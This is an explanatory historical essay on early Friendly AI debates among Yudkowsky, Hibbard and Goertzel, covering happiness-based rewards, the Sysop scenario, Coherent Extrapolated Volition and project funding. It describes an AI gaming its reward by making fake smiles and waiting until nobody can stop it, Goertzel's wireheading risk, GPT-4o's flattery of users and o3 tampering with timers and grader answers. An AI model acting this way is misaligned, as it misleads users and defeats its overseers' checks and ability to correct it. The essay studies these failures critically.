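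Yudkowsky agreed that words were not enough. He wanted a theory of Friendly AI stated entirely in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory input and computations the AI could perform. But he disagreed that it was safe to begin with a simple measurement and let the machine develop it.

### Mannequins

On 29 May Hibbard drafted a legal rule under which powerful learning machines would have human happiness as their only initial reward. Yudkowsky replied the same day. According to the passage that Hibbard quoted in his answer, a drug that made everyone blissful would satisfy the rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In the better-known version, from a book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in 2006, the AI fills the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

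1. The machine's reward depends on a sign of happiness, such as a smile, and not on happiness itself.
2. While the machine is weak, the easiest way to get more smiles is to make people happy, so it behaves well.
3. A much more capable machine could produce the sign without the happiness.
4. Artificial smiles would be far cheaper than happy people, so it would get more reward by making them.
5. It would therefore switch to making them as soon as it could do so without anyone stopping it.

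The second step makes the danger hard to detect. A machine that cares about people and one that cares about smiles behave alike in the laboratory, so the engineers cannot tell from good results there which one they have built.

Hibbard replied that the argument described a simple reflex, not an intelligent mind. Earlier that month he had compared his machine to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As the child comes to understand the world, those simple values grow into a much richer attachment. His machine would likewise learn to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was one of his own simple values, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

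Hibbard's example works against his argument. If he valued only the sound, the tape recording would be enough. He rejects it because he cares about his wife, and the sound is his evidence that she is happy. Babies grow up to care about their mothers in this way, but their brains evolved for family life, and Hibbard gave no reason why a machine that starts with only a smile detector should develop the same way.

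Hibbard had a stronger argument when he said that Yudkowsky's objection would count against any value defined by what a machine can observe, including the typed approval in Yudkowsky's own design. Yudkowsky wanted approval to serve only as evidence about the goal, while Hibbard made the smile the source of the reward. But Yudkowsky had not shown how to build a machine that would use approval that way.

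### The exchange of June 2006

The draft chapter quoted Hibbard's 2001 paper as an example of technical failure, and Hibbard objected. In *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered his complaints one by one on 6 June.

Next to the quotation from Hibbard, the chapter told a story about the US Army, in which researchers trained a neural network to pick out photographs of forest containing camouflaged tanks. The network seemed to work until somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have found a first-hand report. Hibbard protested that he had never proposed using that kind of network. Yudkowsky replied that the problem arises whenever a machine learns from labelled examples, and that Hibbard had not described any method that avoided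 it.

Hibbard also thought the smiling faces were absurd. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will be able to build a recogniser that outperforms humans and will not mistake a molecular drawing for a person. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

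On 12 June Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer, which separates telling two things apart from putting them in different classes. Any computer can tell a photograph of a person from a drawing of a smile, since the two files differ. Whether both count as "happy" is a separate matter, and nothing in either picture settles it. He imagined an AI that learns from three smiles, labelled as good examples, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled as bad ones. As a superintelligence it meets eighteen new things, including galaxies, tiny factories, two smiling people and three smiley faces. At least two rules fit everything it learned:

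| | "A person smiling" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 good training examples | Yes | Yes |
| The 12 bad training examples | No | No |
| 2 new smiling people | Yes | Yes |
| 3 tiny smiley faces | No | Yes |

The fifteen labels alone rule out none of the 2^18, or 262,144, ways to sort eighteen new things into two classes. The way the AI learns determines which one it chooses, and the programmers may not know what rule it has learned. Yudkowsky wrote that more computing power does not help, and that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

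Hibbard answered on 15 June that people face the same problem and solve it. They agree on most classifications well enough to understand one another, and nearly everyone agrees that a smiley face is not a human. An AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn to classify as they do.

He had already changed his design to allow for this. In a 2004 paper he replaced the permanently wired recogniser with two learning processes that run side by side. One keeps learning to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and is rewarded for happiness as the first process defines it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. In his version of the failure, the AI now builds tiny loudspeakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and counts them as people agreeing.

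### Whether a better recogniser would be enough

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails by his own principle. In May 2003 he wrote that values and intelligence are independent, which is close to Bostrom's later orthogonality thesis. In his 2001 design, the recogniser is part of the machine's values, so the rest of the machine can become far more intelligent, and understand that a smiley face is not a person, while the recogniser continues to reward smiley faces.

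Continued learning is a stronger defence, because people can correct the recogniser's mistakes. It works as long as the corrections arrive before the machine can manufacture its own reward. Yudkowsky argued that a young AI never gets corrected about tiny smiling faces, since it cannot make any. Once it can, the reward from making them would far outweigh the frowns of a few billion people.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate the recogniser would have to be. Suppose it gives a living, smiling person a score of 1, and a tiny artificial face only 0.000001, because it is almost certain that the face is not a person. If the material that supports one person could make a billion faces, their total score is

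1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000.

The faces win by a factor of a thousand, although the recogniser is excellent by any ordinary standard.

The result depends on adding up the scores, which Hibbard did not want to do. In 2006 he proposed, among other conditions, that the AI should combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change how many people there are, for instance by averaging. He also wanted it to count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which was unfair, since averaging does remove the advantage of numbers. But averaging doesn't help if the recogniser mistakes a manufactured object for a very happy person. Replacing people with such objects would then raise the average, and the penalty for deaths would deter the AI only if it still counted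 the people it had replaced as dead.

Hibbard later treated the corruption of rewards as a design problem to solve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2014) describes an AI that models each person as they are when it makes its decision. The model explores the future that the AI predicts and rates it between 0 and 1. Someone whom the AI had drugged into bliss might give that life a perfect score, but the rating comes from the model of that person before they were drugged. This is a much better answer to the drug and the mannequins than the one about his wife's voice, though the AI still has to learn an accurate model of each person.

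### Goertzel's young machine

Goertzel agreed with Hibbard that a machine should learn about happiness from people, but he did not think anyone could build the concept in beforehand. In an essay on the morality of AI, Goertzel (2002) divided the values he cared about into easy and hard ones. The easy ones are abstract enough to measure mathematically, so programmers can wire them in from the start: creating new patterns, keeping a diversity of patterns, and preserving old ones that have proved valuable. The hard ones concern life and happiness, concepts that Goertzel thought a young AI would have to form through its own experience.

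His own system, Novamente, had a component called a PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the signals that carry pleasure in the brain. The program acted to satisfy it, and the easy values fed into it automatically. For the hard values, he planned to let human teachers raise the machine's pleasure directly whenever it was around living things or happy people. After enough repetitions, the machine should come to value them. This required the ability to see and hear, which Novamente did not have, and he had put off that work for at least a couple of years.

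He considered waiting until the AI had matured and then connecting its concept of human happiness to the PleasureNode by hand. But the concept would be spread over much of the system, so programmers would struggle to find it and might distort it, and the AI could later undo the connection. He had also learned from experiments with early prototypes that the programs needed a built-in goal of staying healthy, because a young AI has to know that using up all its memory is bad before it can work out that this would be bad for other beings in the long run.

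Goertzel put the abstract values at the top because he believed that minds naturally organise themselves with general concepts controlling more specific ones. He thought friendliness to humans was too specific for the top position, and he expected a self-modifying AI to discard it. By his account, Yudkowsky thought this fairly unlikely, Goertzel thought it extremely likely, and no theory existed that could settle the matter.

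Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, replied that goals tend to be at a middle level of abstraction, where a mind can still form a specific picture. "Dog" is at that level, while "animal" is too general and "spaniel" too narrow. He saw no great difficulty in keeping even an abstract Friendliness stable if the AI kept getting feedback from experience, even if that was only a programmer pressing a yes/no button. A year later he warned Hibbard about what a powerful machine might do to the people whose reactions it learned from.

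Goertzel's teaching is open to wireheading, since a machine that can reach its PleasureNode directly no longer needs teachers or happy people. Another problem is that the values he most expected to last, such as the creation of new patterns, can be satisfied without humans. This troubled him less than it would have troubled Hibbard, who trusted only values grounded in human welfare. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) had written that what he valued most in humanity, including love and creativity, was not tied to the human form. He thought it was "anybody's guess" whether an AI would keep its first values after rewriting itself many times, but that the hard values had "at least a prayer".

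### Learned preferences in use

Companies now train language models on human reactions much as Hibbard suggested, except that the reactions are judgements about text. People compare two answers and choose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. These are Hibbard's two stages, a learned recogniser followed by a learner trained to satisfy it. Developers usually keep the language model close to its starting point, because optimising too hard for the score makes its answers worse.

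The failure Yudkowsky described is known in this field as reward hacking. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which retells the story of the smiling faces, defines it as exploiting loopholes to maximise reward without achieving the intended goal.

A case from April 2025 closely resembles Hibbard's proposal. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone, and training had favored such answers over ones that were good for the user. The problem arose without superintelligence or any plan on the model's part. It ended quickly because people noticed and the company could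 restore the old version, and Hibbard was counting on this kind of correction.

The charge of contradiction looks weaker after a finding from June 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated on programming tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it might tamper with the timing or look up the grader's stored answer. METR asked the model ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time. Hibbard was right that a capable system would learn to classify such things as people do, but o3 cheated even though it could tell cheating from honest work, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

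Automatic tests rather than human reactions produced the scores in METR's tasks, so the finding bears more on reinforcement learning in general than on happiness as a reward. Both cases support the claim that a learner will pursue a sign rather than the thing it stands for when the two differ. They are much weaker evidence for the last step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which the machine waits until nobody can stop it, because neither model could have prevented its developers from changing it.

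## Whose wishes a Friendly AI should carry out

*Creating Friendly AI* is mainly about how to give an AI the right goal and ensure that the goal lasts. Yudkowsky assumed that the right goal was to respect each person's will, which he called volition. Around 2000 he worked out what a superintelligence with this goal would probably do, and called the result the Sysop scenario. In 2004 he proposed that the AI should start from humankind as a whole and find out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He called this Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV.

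### An operating system for matter

A sysop, or system operator, is the person who runs a shared computer. Yudkowsky was writing about a "Sysop Mind" on the Extropians list by March 2000, as an alternative to uploading oneself before anyone built a superintelligence. He gave a fuller account in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are uploads. They live in "polises", computers a few metres across that hold enormous numbers of minds, and they live in peace. Yudkowsky thought Egan had skipped over the reason for the peace, and he saw two ways for such a world to go wrong:

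- New superintelligences keep appearing, like cards turned over from a deck. Most are good, but sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it takes everyone who is not already behind another superintelligence's defences. If one in a hundred is an aggressor, the chance of at least one among 300 is 95 per cent.
- Defences are perfect, so nobody can break into a polis whose rulers create trillions of minds in order to torture them. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis".

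Yudkowsky expected a Friendly superintelligence to prevent both by controlling matter at the lowest level, much as an operating system controls a computer's disk. An ordinary program cannot write to the disk directly. It sends a request to the operating system, which blocks any request that would damage another user's files. People would likewise act on matter through the superintelligence, or Sysop. They could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but in Yudkowsky's example, someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Communities could live by their own rules on top of this system, but those rules could not allow anyone to abuse another mind.

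After a hard takeoff, the Sysop would offer each of the six billion people then alive a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with an equal share of the Solar System. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so redividing the matter for every new person could make everybody poor within seconds. Yudkowsky suggested dividing it only once, and requiring anyone who created a new citizen to give that citizen enough computing power to live on.

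He insisted that all this was a prediction and that programmers should not build it in. If a Friendly AI found that neither danger was real, or that no single entity could safely hold so much power, it would not become a Sysop.

### Objections to a single guardian

*The Politics of Transhumanism* records that the Extropian principle of spontaneous order favoured decentralised and voluntary coordination. A single guardian of all matter, even a kind one, conflicted with that principle. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Gordon Worley (2001) complained that the Sysop would forbid him some uses of his own computers, even though his own nanobots would have built them. He thought most of history's problems came from people trying to control resources that belonged to others, and he would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely "inside a cage".

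Yudkowsky answered such complaints with what he called his Standing Challenge, which was to name one concrete thing that a person should be able to do and that a Sysop would prevent. Robert Bradbury, another list member, proposed making a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours. Few people think anyone should be able to do that, so the example helps Yudkowsky more than it hurts him. But it exposes a gap in the rule. If the maker designed her to want to die on schedule, nobody would violate her will, and the Sysop would need a further rule about which wishes people may build into others.

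The challenge also misses part of Worley's complaint. A servant whose master grants every request still depends on the master staying kind. Jim Fehlinger raised a practical form of this worry, arguing that the Sysop would have to out-think any group of people who might conspire against it, so it would have to grow more intelligent as they did, possibly for ever. He asked what would happen if it changed in some unforeseen way, and whether people could leave or unanimously decide to get rid of it.

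Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has concluded the Sysop arrangement is best. If the arrangement failed, he said, the AI would give it up, and people could go their own way. His answer works only if the AI remains Friendly. Fehlinger had asked about a change in the AI itself, and an AI that had stopped being Friendly would have no reason to step down.

The argument resumed on 3 August 2001, when Brian Atkins told the Extropians list that the scenario was "volition-based" and forced nobody to do anything. He asked what stable outcome there could be other than a Sysop or total death. A list member who posted as Reason asked how the Sysop would stop people from using their freedom to dismantle it. Reason argued that it would have to use force, so this was "not a free society", and that it resembled central planning. But any state that forbids slavery also uses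 force, and few libertarians object to that. Fehlinger's question about how people could replace a guardian that had gone wrong is harder to answer.

Anders Sandberg made the most careful case against the Sysop scenario, which he compared to rule by an enlightened despot. Such a ruler needs accurate information about what everybody wants. An AI that tracked this would have to process about as much information as the rest of society, so either growth would have to stop or society would use most of its resources to monitor itself. There might also be threats that no finite computation could identify in advance. If the Sysop ran into one, everyone could perish with it, because people would not have been free to spread out and develop in different directions. Sandberg preferred a messy world in which disasters happen and countermeasures keep evolving.

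Atkins answered that the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being under its protection, and could store what it learned about each new thing. But as Fehlinger had seen, a group might still defeat a guardian that was only as intelligent as the smartest individual. Atkins also thought the Sysop could simulate anything suspicious to see what it does. But a simulation shows only what a program has done so far, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The Sysop could avoid some of this problem by blocking harmful acts when someone attempts them. Atkins fairly pointed out, about the alternative, that surviving the nuclear age so far does not show that humanity would survive once six billion individuals each had far greater powers.

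Alex Bokov had made a less drastic proposal in September 2000. He wanted an "EarthWeb", a decentralised system that he thought would be easier to achieve than a superintelligence and friendly to human goals by definition. He thought it might also be enough to prevent a technological disaster. Yudkowsky replied that the EarthWeb would be only as friendly as it was smart, and saw no reason why it should be benevolent all the time.

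By August 2001 the Singularity Institute had removed almost every mention of the Sysop from its website. It wrote instead about a "Transition Guide", a Friendly AI that would decide for itself how much to take over. In December Yudkowsky still argued that people feared the Sysop only because they pictured a human chief. He wrote that a mind with no wish to boss anyone around could be as impartial as a law of physics. This comparison assumes that the programmers succeed in building such a mind. On 6 December he lost patience and told the list, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked".

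Yudkowsky added that they should leave the Singularity blank.

### What Fred wants

The Sysop was supposed to protect what people want, but people often ask for things they don't want. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in an essay he first called "Collective Volition". Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) carried his announcement, where he joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the whole human species agreed.

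The finished version, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), begins with an example in which a man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

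A helper who knows Fred's volition still has to decide how to act on it. Someone who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside, hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. They could also let him make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time.

Yudkowsky then made the question harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and the different people he might become would write different AIs. Yet even today's Fred would not want a machine to turn the Solar System into paperclips. Yudkowsky used three terms for how far, and how reliably, anyone can work out such wishes:

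- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as he hears where the diamond is. At a medium distance, he would need a long education first. At a long distance, he could not understand the wish at all.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If nobody can say more than that Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition has spread.
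- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred's volition is muddled if he would refuse a banana when he had one and complain when he didn't.

He thought that people acting on a friend's behalf should stay close to what the friend wants now, because they are bad at predicting what the friend would want after long reflection and too fond of interfering for the friend's own good.

### From Fred to humankind

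In CEV the AI makes this kind of prediction for everyone alive. It predicts what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Knowing more covers cases like the diamond, and thinking faster covers better solutions a person would find with another week of thought.

Another example illustrates the condition about better people. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, but the AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That person would be horrified by the plan, so Fred's extrapolated volition does not include the murder. The last condition accounts for the way people change one another's minds. The AI would misjudge what people would want if it imagined each of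 them growing wiser alone.

The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree, or cohere. Strong and consistent wishes count for more, so the majority does not always prevail. Yudkowsky wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. He gave no formula, but if each person in the larger group had a weight of 0.1 and each in the smaller group a weight of 1, the totals per 100 people would be 6 against 10.

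Preventing something should also require less agreement than bringing it about. If there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not start feeding everyone cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky partly withdrew them. He realised that he had confused a pleasant way to run the world with a procedure for deciding how to run it, and he wanted CEV to be the procedure. It might produce a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, or it might shut itself down. On SL4 he explained that the collective volition would be the same process that made decisions about the AI's own code, not something outside the AI that it tried to satisfy.

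He rejected giving each individual their own wish, an approach closer to the Sysop, for the same reason. A collective procedure can hand power to individuals later. But if the programmers start with separate individuals, nobody can later change the rules for how those individuals affect one another, so the programmers must get the rules right the first time. He added that a baby's own volition, extrapolated alone, might not lead to a human adult.

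### Whether the wishes would agree

Yudkowsky expected people to enjoy arguing about what CEV would decide and to neglect the technical work. He therefore announced that people would have to pay to argue about CEV's decisions on SL4, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity, though they could still point out problems for free.

Many readers asked how the AI would force people's wishes to agree. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't, and that it might find that humanity didn't want anything coherent. He hoped they would agree, partly because many disagreements rest on mistakes about facts, which more knowledge would remove. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, like those between Israelis and Palestinians, while goodwill toward everyone, like Gandhi's, adds up.

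The second reason is weak, because two peoples who don't hate each other may still want the same land. Extrapolation might even create disagreement. A commenter in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that people's ideas of who they would like to be differ more than their everyday wishes do, so agreement gets harder the further the AI extrapolates. The commenter suggested combining people's present wishes first and then extrapolating the result. That would give more agreement at the start, but it would build today's errors into the compromise.

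Yudkowsky says, in an explanation quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, that "coherent" means the AI should act only where people's wishes agree and keep options open elsewhere. The word was never a claim that their wishes will agree, he says. This approach makes disagreement much less dangerous, but an AI that finds little agreement will also do little, and by Yudkowsky's account careless projects would meanwhile be getting closer to building something lethal.

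### The programmers' influence

Somebody still has to write the first version of the procedure, and Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable versions might lead to different final results, each acceptable by its own standards. He could accept this as long as the result was a good place to live. He wanted programmers to behave as they would want their opponents to behave. He imagined al-Qaeda members building a superintelligence and considered what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. They could not expect him to follow the Qur'an, so in his example the best they could do would be to tell him to extrapolate everyone's wishes, including those of Muslims, and they should then take that advice themselves.

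He also limited how often programmers could start again if they disliked the result. Three attempts seemed acceptable to him, because choosing one of three results gives them only about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of three). Sixteen attempts would give them too much room to pick the future they preferred.

In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered the essay an improvement on the institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on words like "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. But he thought it still discounted politics before the Singularity. The advice to the al-Qaeda programmers works only on people who already doubt their own wisdom, and the people who control a project may not have such doubts.

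### Cruel majorities and the Last Judge

Yudkowsky himself raised the most disturbing objection, which was that perhaps only 20 per cent of people would become kinder if they knew more and thought longer. The other 80 per cent might then agree to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV, although the Sysop had been meant to prevent it.

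Christian Rovner, who called himself a pure libertarian, was uneasy that a majority could coerce individuals in this way. Yudkowsky replied that, for the AI, a right exists only if the AI can find it in human minds. He said that if he wrote a list of rights into the procedure himself, he would be taking over the world, and he expected at least three out of ten to be wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would produce a bill of rights anyway.

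As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could switch the AI off but could not steer it. This is better than no check, but the judge's job would be very hard. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage, and Yudkowsky was sure that something about a good future would horrify people today. The judge would have to tell moral progress from moral disaster, a judgment that Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) was supposed to make unnecessary.

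### Computing it, and for whom

Yudkowsky imagined the AI modelling every human mind in detail, then applying changes to the models, such as new knowledge or fifty more years of life. He didn't think the predictions had to be exact. If the AI were 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some emergency measure, that could be enough to act on. He had no good answer to the worry that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

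The essay contains no method for any of this. It describes the AI as taking its knowledge of Fred and doing "something complicated". In August 2005 the SL4 post *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* called all such ideas "highly science-fictional", and suggested that by the time anyone could build such a machine, humanity would have either handed power to its creations or learned that it never had any. The missing method matters more than the other objections, because without a specified procedure nobody can say whether wishes would converge or how cruel they might be.

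The procedure also starts with humans only. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolated majority to decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round, and he listed keeping them in cages among the practices that later generations might regard as a crime. Chimpanzees would depend entirely on human sympathy. Yudkowsky argued for including everybody because each side would demand it of the other. Animals cannot demand anything, so this argument gives no reason to include them, even though they most need the protection.

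### Yudkowsky's later view

Yudkowsky never thought CEV was the main problem. In the essay he ranked choosing a good task for the AI below the harder job of building one that would pursue any chosen task without wiping people out, and he warned that he might scrap CEV in 2005. He kept it as a description of what an ideal superintelligence should do. But in a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, published in June 2022, he wrote that CEV was out of reach for a first attempt because human values are too complicated to teach a machine when there is no room for error. By January 2026 he considered Friendly AI as a whole a failure.

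## Whether companies, militaries or small groups would build it first

A Friendly AI design would not protect anyone if someone with a worse design finished first. Yudkowsky wanted a small group of idealists to build the first self-improving AI, and at one time he wanted thousands of volunteers to help them. Goertzel started a company and hoped to pay for a thinking machine by selling parts of it. Hibbard thought the United States government might eventually take on the job. Their answers depended largely on how much work each thought was left.

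### Yudkowsky's plan for an industry

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky argued that a mind is too complex for any single project with realistic funding to build. A group working alone would spend everything it had on writing and debugging a few basic tools. He wanted a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010 or earlier and expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world. At the rate of progress at the time, he expected AI around 2020. He thought only a whole industry could work fast enough, as the growth of the Web had shown.

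His route to a seed AI began with ordinary software:

1. Write Flare, a programming language whose programs and data share a format that is easy to extend and annotate. It would be easier to explain than AI and would attract the first volunteers.
2. Write Aicore, a general framework for reasoning, and give away its source code. Other programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as a company's cash flow.
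3. Aim the first versions at software development, where they would find bugs and make programs cheaper to write. Businesses would then have a reason to use and improve them.
4. Use the industry's tools, profits and trained programmers to build a seed AI called Elisson.
5. When Elisson seems able to keep improving itself, quietly rent the best available supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and run it there.

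Yudkowsky chose software development partly for the money. By his figures, information technology accounted for half of US capital spending, so even modest savings would pay for a lot of AI research. A program that understands source code is also a step towards one that can rewrite its own code.

He hoped that volunteers would be working on Flare within a year and that Aicore would do something impressive within three, though neither program existed yet. He expected a substantial number of users after four years, leaving six years for everything else. These estimates were "wild guesses".

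Yudkowsky's model was Linux, the operating system that volunteers around the world had written. But Linux programmers could copy the general design of an older system, Unix, and could easily tell whether theirs worked, while Aicore's programmers would have no working artificial mind to copy. Yudkowsky foresaw part of this difficulty when he listed "severe differences of opinion about how minds should work" among the risks to Aicore.

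He worried about companies mainly as owners of patents. A company's patent on a method that every mind needs would last twenty years, longer than he thought humanity had. He proposed a licence under which anyone who built on Aicore would have to let open-source projects use the resulting inventions.

### Money and control

Under the plan, a nonprofit, the future Singularity Institute, would coordinate the work. Yudkowsky estimated what it could do with different amounts of money, and warned that the figures might be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

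| Money available | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Register as a charity and accept donations |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Pay one programmer to work on Flare and Yudkowsky to work on Aicore |
| About $10 million | Employ teams of programmers and writers, and perhaps make a small start on Elisson |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Reach the Singularity, perhaps before nanotechnological war |

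He thought $100,000 would be enough to begin, with $300,000 available to make sure the project lasted three years. He hoped most of the later money would come from Silicon Valley millionaires. He rejected venture capital because a start-up would take too long and probably fail, and because investors would insist on owning the core program. He thought their ownership would leave the project with ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers.

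Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was that a nonprofit's directors, who had once thought the Singularity sounded exciting, would want to stop the seed AI or add something like Asimov's laws once it was ready to run. He wanted the engineers to decide, not the board, a vote or a government. Contracts would let the staff leave together without penalty, and open source code would let them take the project with them. The institute would also publish its accounts and salaries so that a breakaway group could easily copy the organisation.

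This protects careful engineers from a foolish board, but it also means the board can do little if the engineers are reckless. Yudkowsky assumed that anyone who understood the AI intimately would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". A similar conflict broke out at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff won because they could credibly threaten to leave, as Yudkowsky had intended engineers to be able to do, but they needed a very rich company to go to.

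Yudkowsky soon gave up much of the plan. In a note he added after the institute was founded in July 2000, he wrote that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. The institute no longer intended to use open source, and might not need an AI industry at all. He gave the technical reason that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought, and did not mention the danger of careless people using his work.

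The change removed the plan's central premise, that no single project would be enough. It also brought him closer to his 1998 claim that he could build a transhuman AI in five years with enough support. He kept the industrial route as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he hoped. Seed AI did prove harder, but the institute never created the industry either, and it eventually moved from programming to theory and advocacy.

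### Webmind

Goertzel accepted money from investors, which Yudkowsky did not want. He returned to the United States from a research post in Australia in 1997 and, with five others, started a company called Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind. Goertzel (2001) writes in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that they set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program". He hoped that it would read the internet, add to it, and help turn the network into a "global brain".

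The family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street analyst, provided the first money, which was enough for about three months. To keep going after that, the founders planned to use parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets from the news.

During the internet boom, investors were willing to fund such projects. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* brought in wealthy readers. A partner at the first venture capital firm to back Webmind called it "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", because investors would either become very rich or be able to say they had taken part in an interesting swindle. Goertzel eventually raised about $21 million. The staff grew to 130, including 60 in Brazil under Cassio Pennachin, who had answered an online job advertisement as a 21-year-old student.

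The company's program, the AI Engine, consisted of many small agents that worked on one another's results. Some found loose associations between ideas, some reasoned about those associations, and others produced new concepts by simulated evolution. Goertzel thought in 1999 that real intelligence was very close, but the code had become so tangled that the Brazilian team had to rewrite its core. The company then realised that it was building something like a baby, which people would have to teach.

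At the start of 2001 all the parts of the system ran together for the first time. It was hundreds of times too slow to teach. Its hundreds of settings also affected one another, and at that speed nobody could run enough experiments to find the right values. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most important thought processes in about 5,000 lines of faster code, which gave Goertzel new hope. He described the thinking machine as three-quarters finished, but he had thought it nearly finished twice before.

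Webmind's products didn't earn enough to keep the company going. Customers had met too many frauds to trust its program for predicting markets. Its program for sorting documents into categories found a few buyers, but many of the likely customers were internet companies that were failing too. An overseas media company negotiated over a large investment for eight months and then withdrew, according to Webmind's announcement, while the two sides were arranging the bank transfer. A smaller rescue failed after a scandal involving one of the investors, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. The Brazilian staff, who had known little about the trouble, learned from a short email that it was their last day.

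Goertzel blamed bad luck, weak marketing and his own inexperience. He wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as designers of new computer chips sometimes do. He also wrote that nobody can run creative research like a business, because nobody knows in advance which experiments will be useful. This supports Yudkowsky's doubts about venture capital. But investors gave Webmind seventy times the $300,000 that Yudkowsky thought would sustain his project for three years, and even that was not enough to show whether the design could think.

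Goertzel tried again on a smaller scale. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (2001) describes a new firm of about a dozen former Webmind staff. They wanted to use an AI technology called Biomind to dominate the market for software that analyses data on genes and proteins. His next general AI system was Novamente, and the company of the same name aimed to sell programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Goertzel ran Novamente while he was also director of research at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit. Neither the company nor the nonprofit led to human-level AI.

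### Armies and governments

Yudkowsky expected armed forces to race for nanotechnology rather than AI. *The Plan to Singularity* describes powerful organisations developing nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, denying them to everyone else, and using them for blackmail or attack. He thought this would be worse than the nuclear arms race because the new weapons would lack the features that had made nuclear war unlikely. In case they arrived before AI, he wanted designs ready for survival stations in space and for a crude seed AI that could run on the enormously powerful computers nanotechnology would make possible.

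His plan described governments mostly as a source of trouble. He wanted "no interference from politicians" and thought the project should keep copies of its work in several countries, in case new laws forced it to move to Australia or even China. He gave little thought to whether a government might build a seed AI itself.

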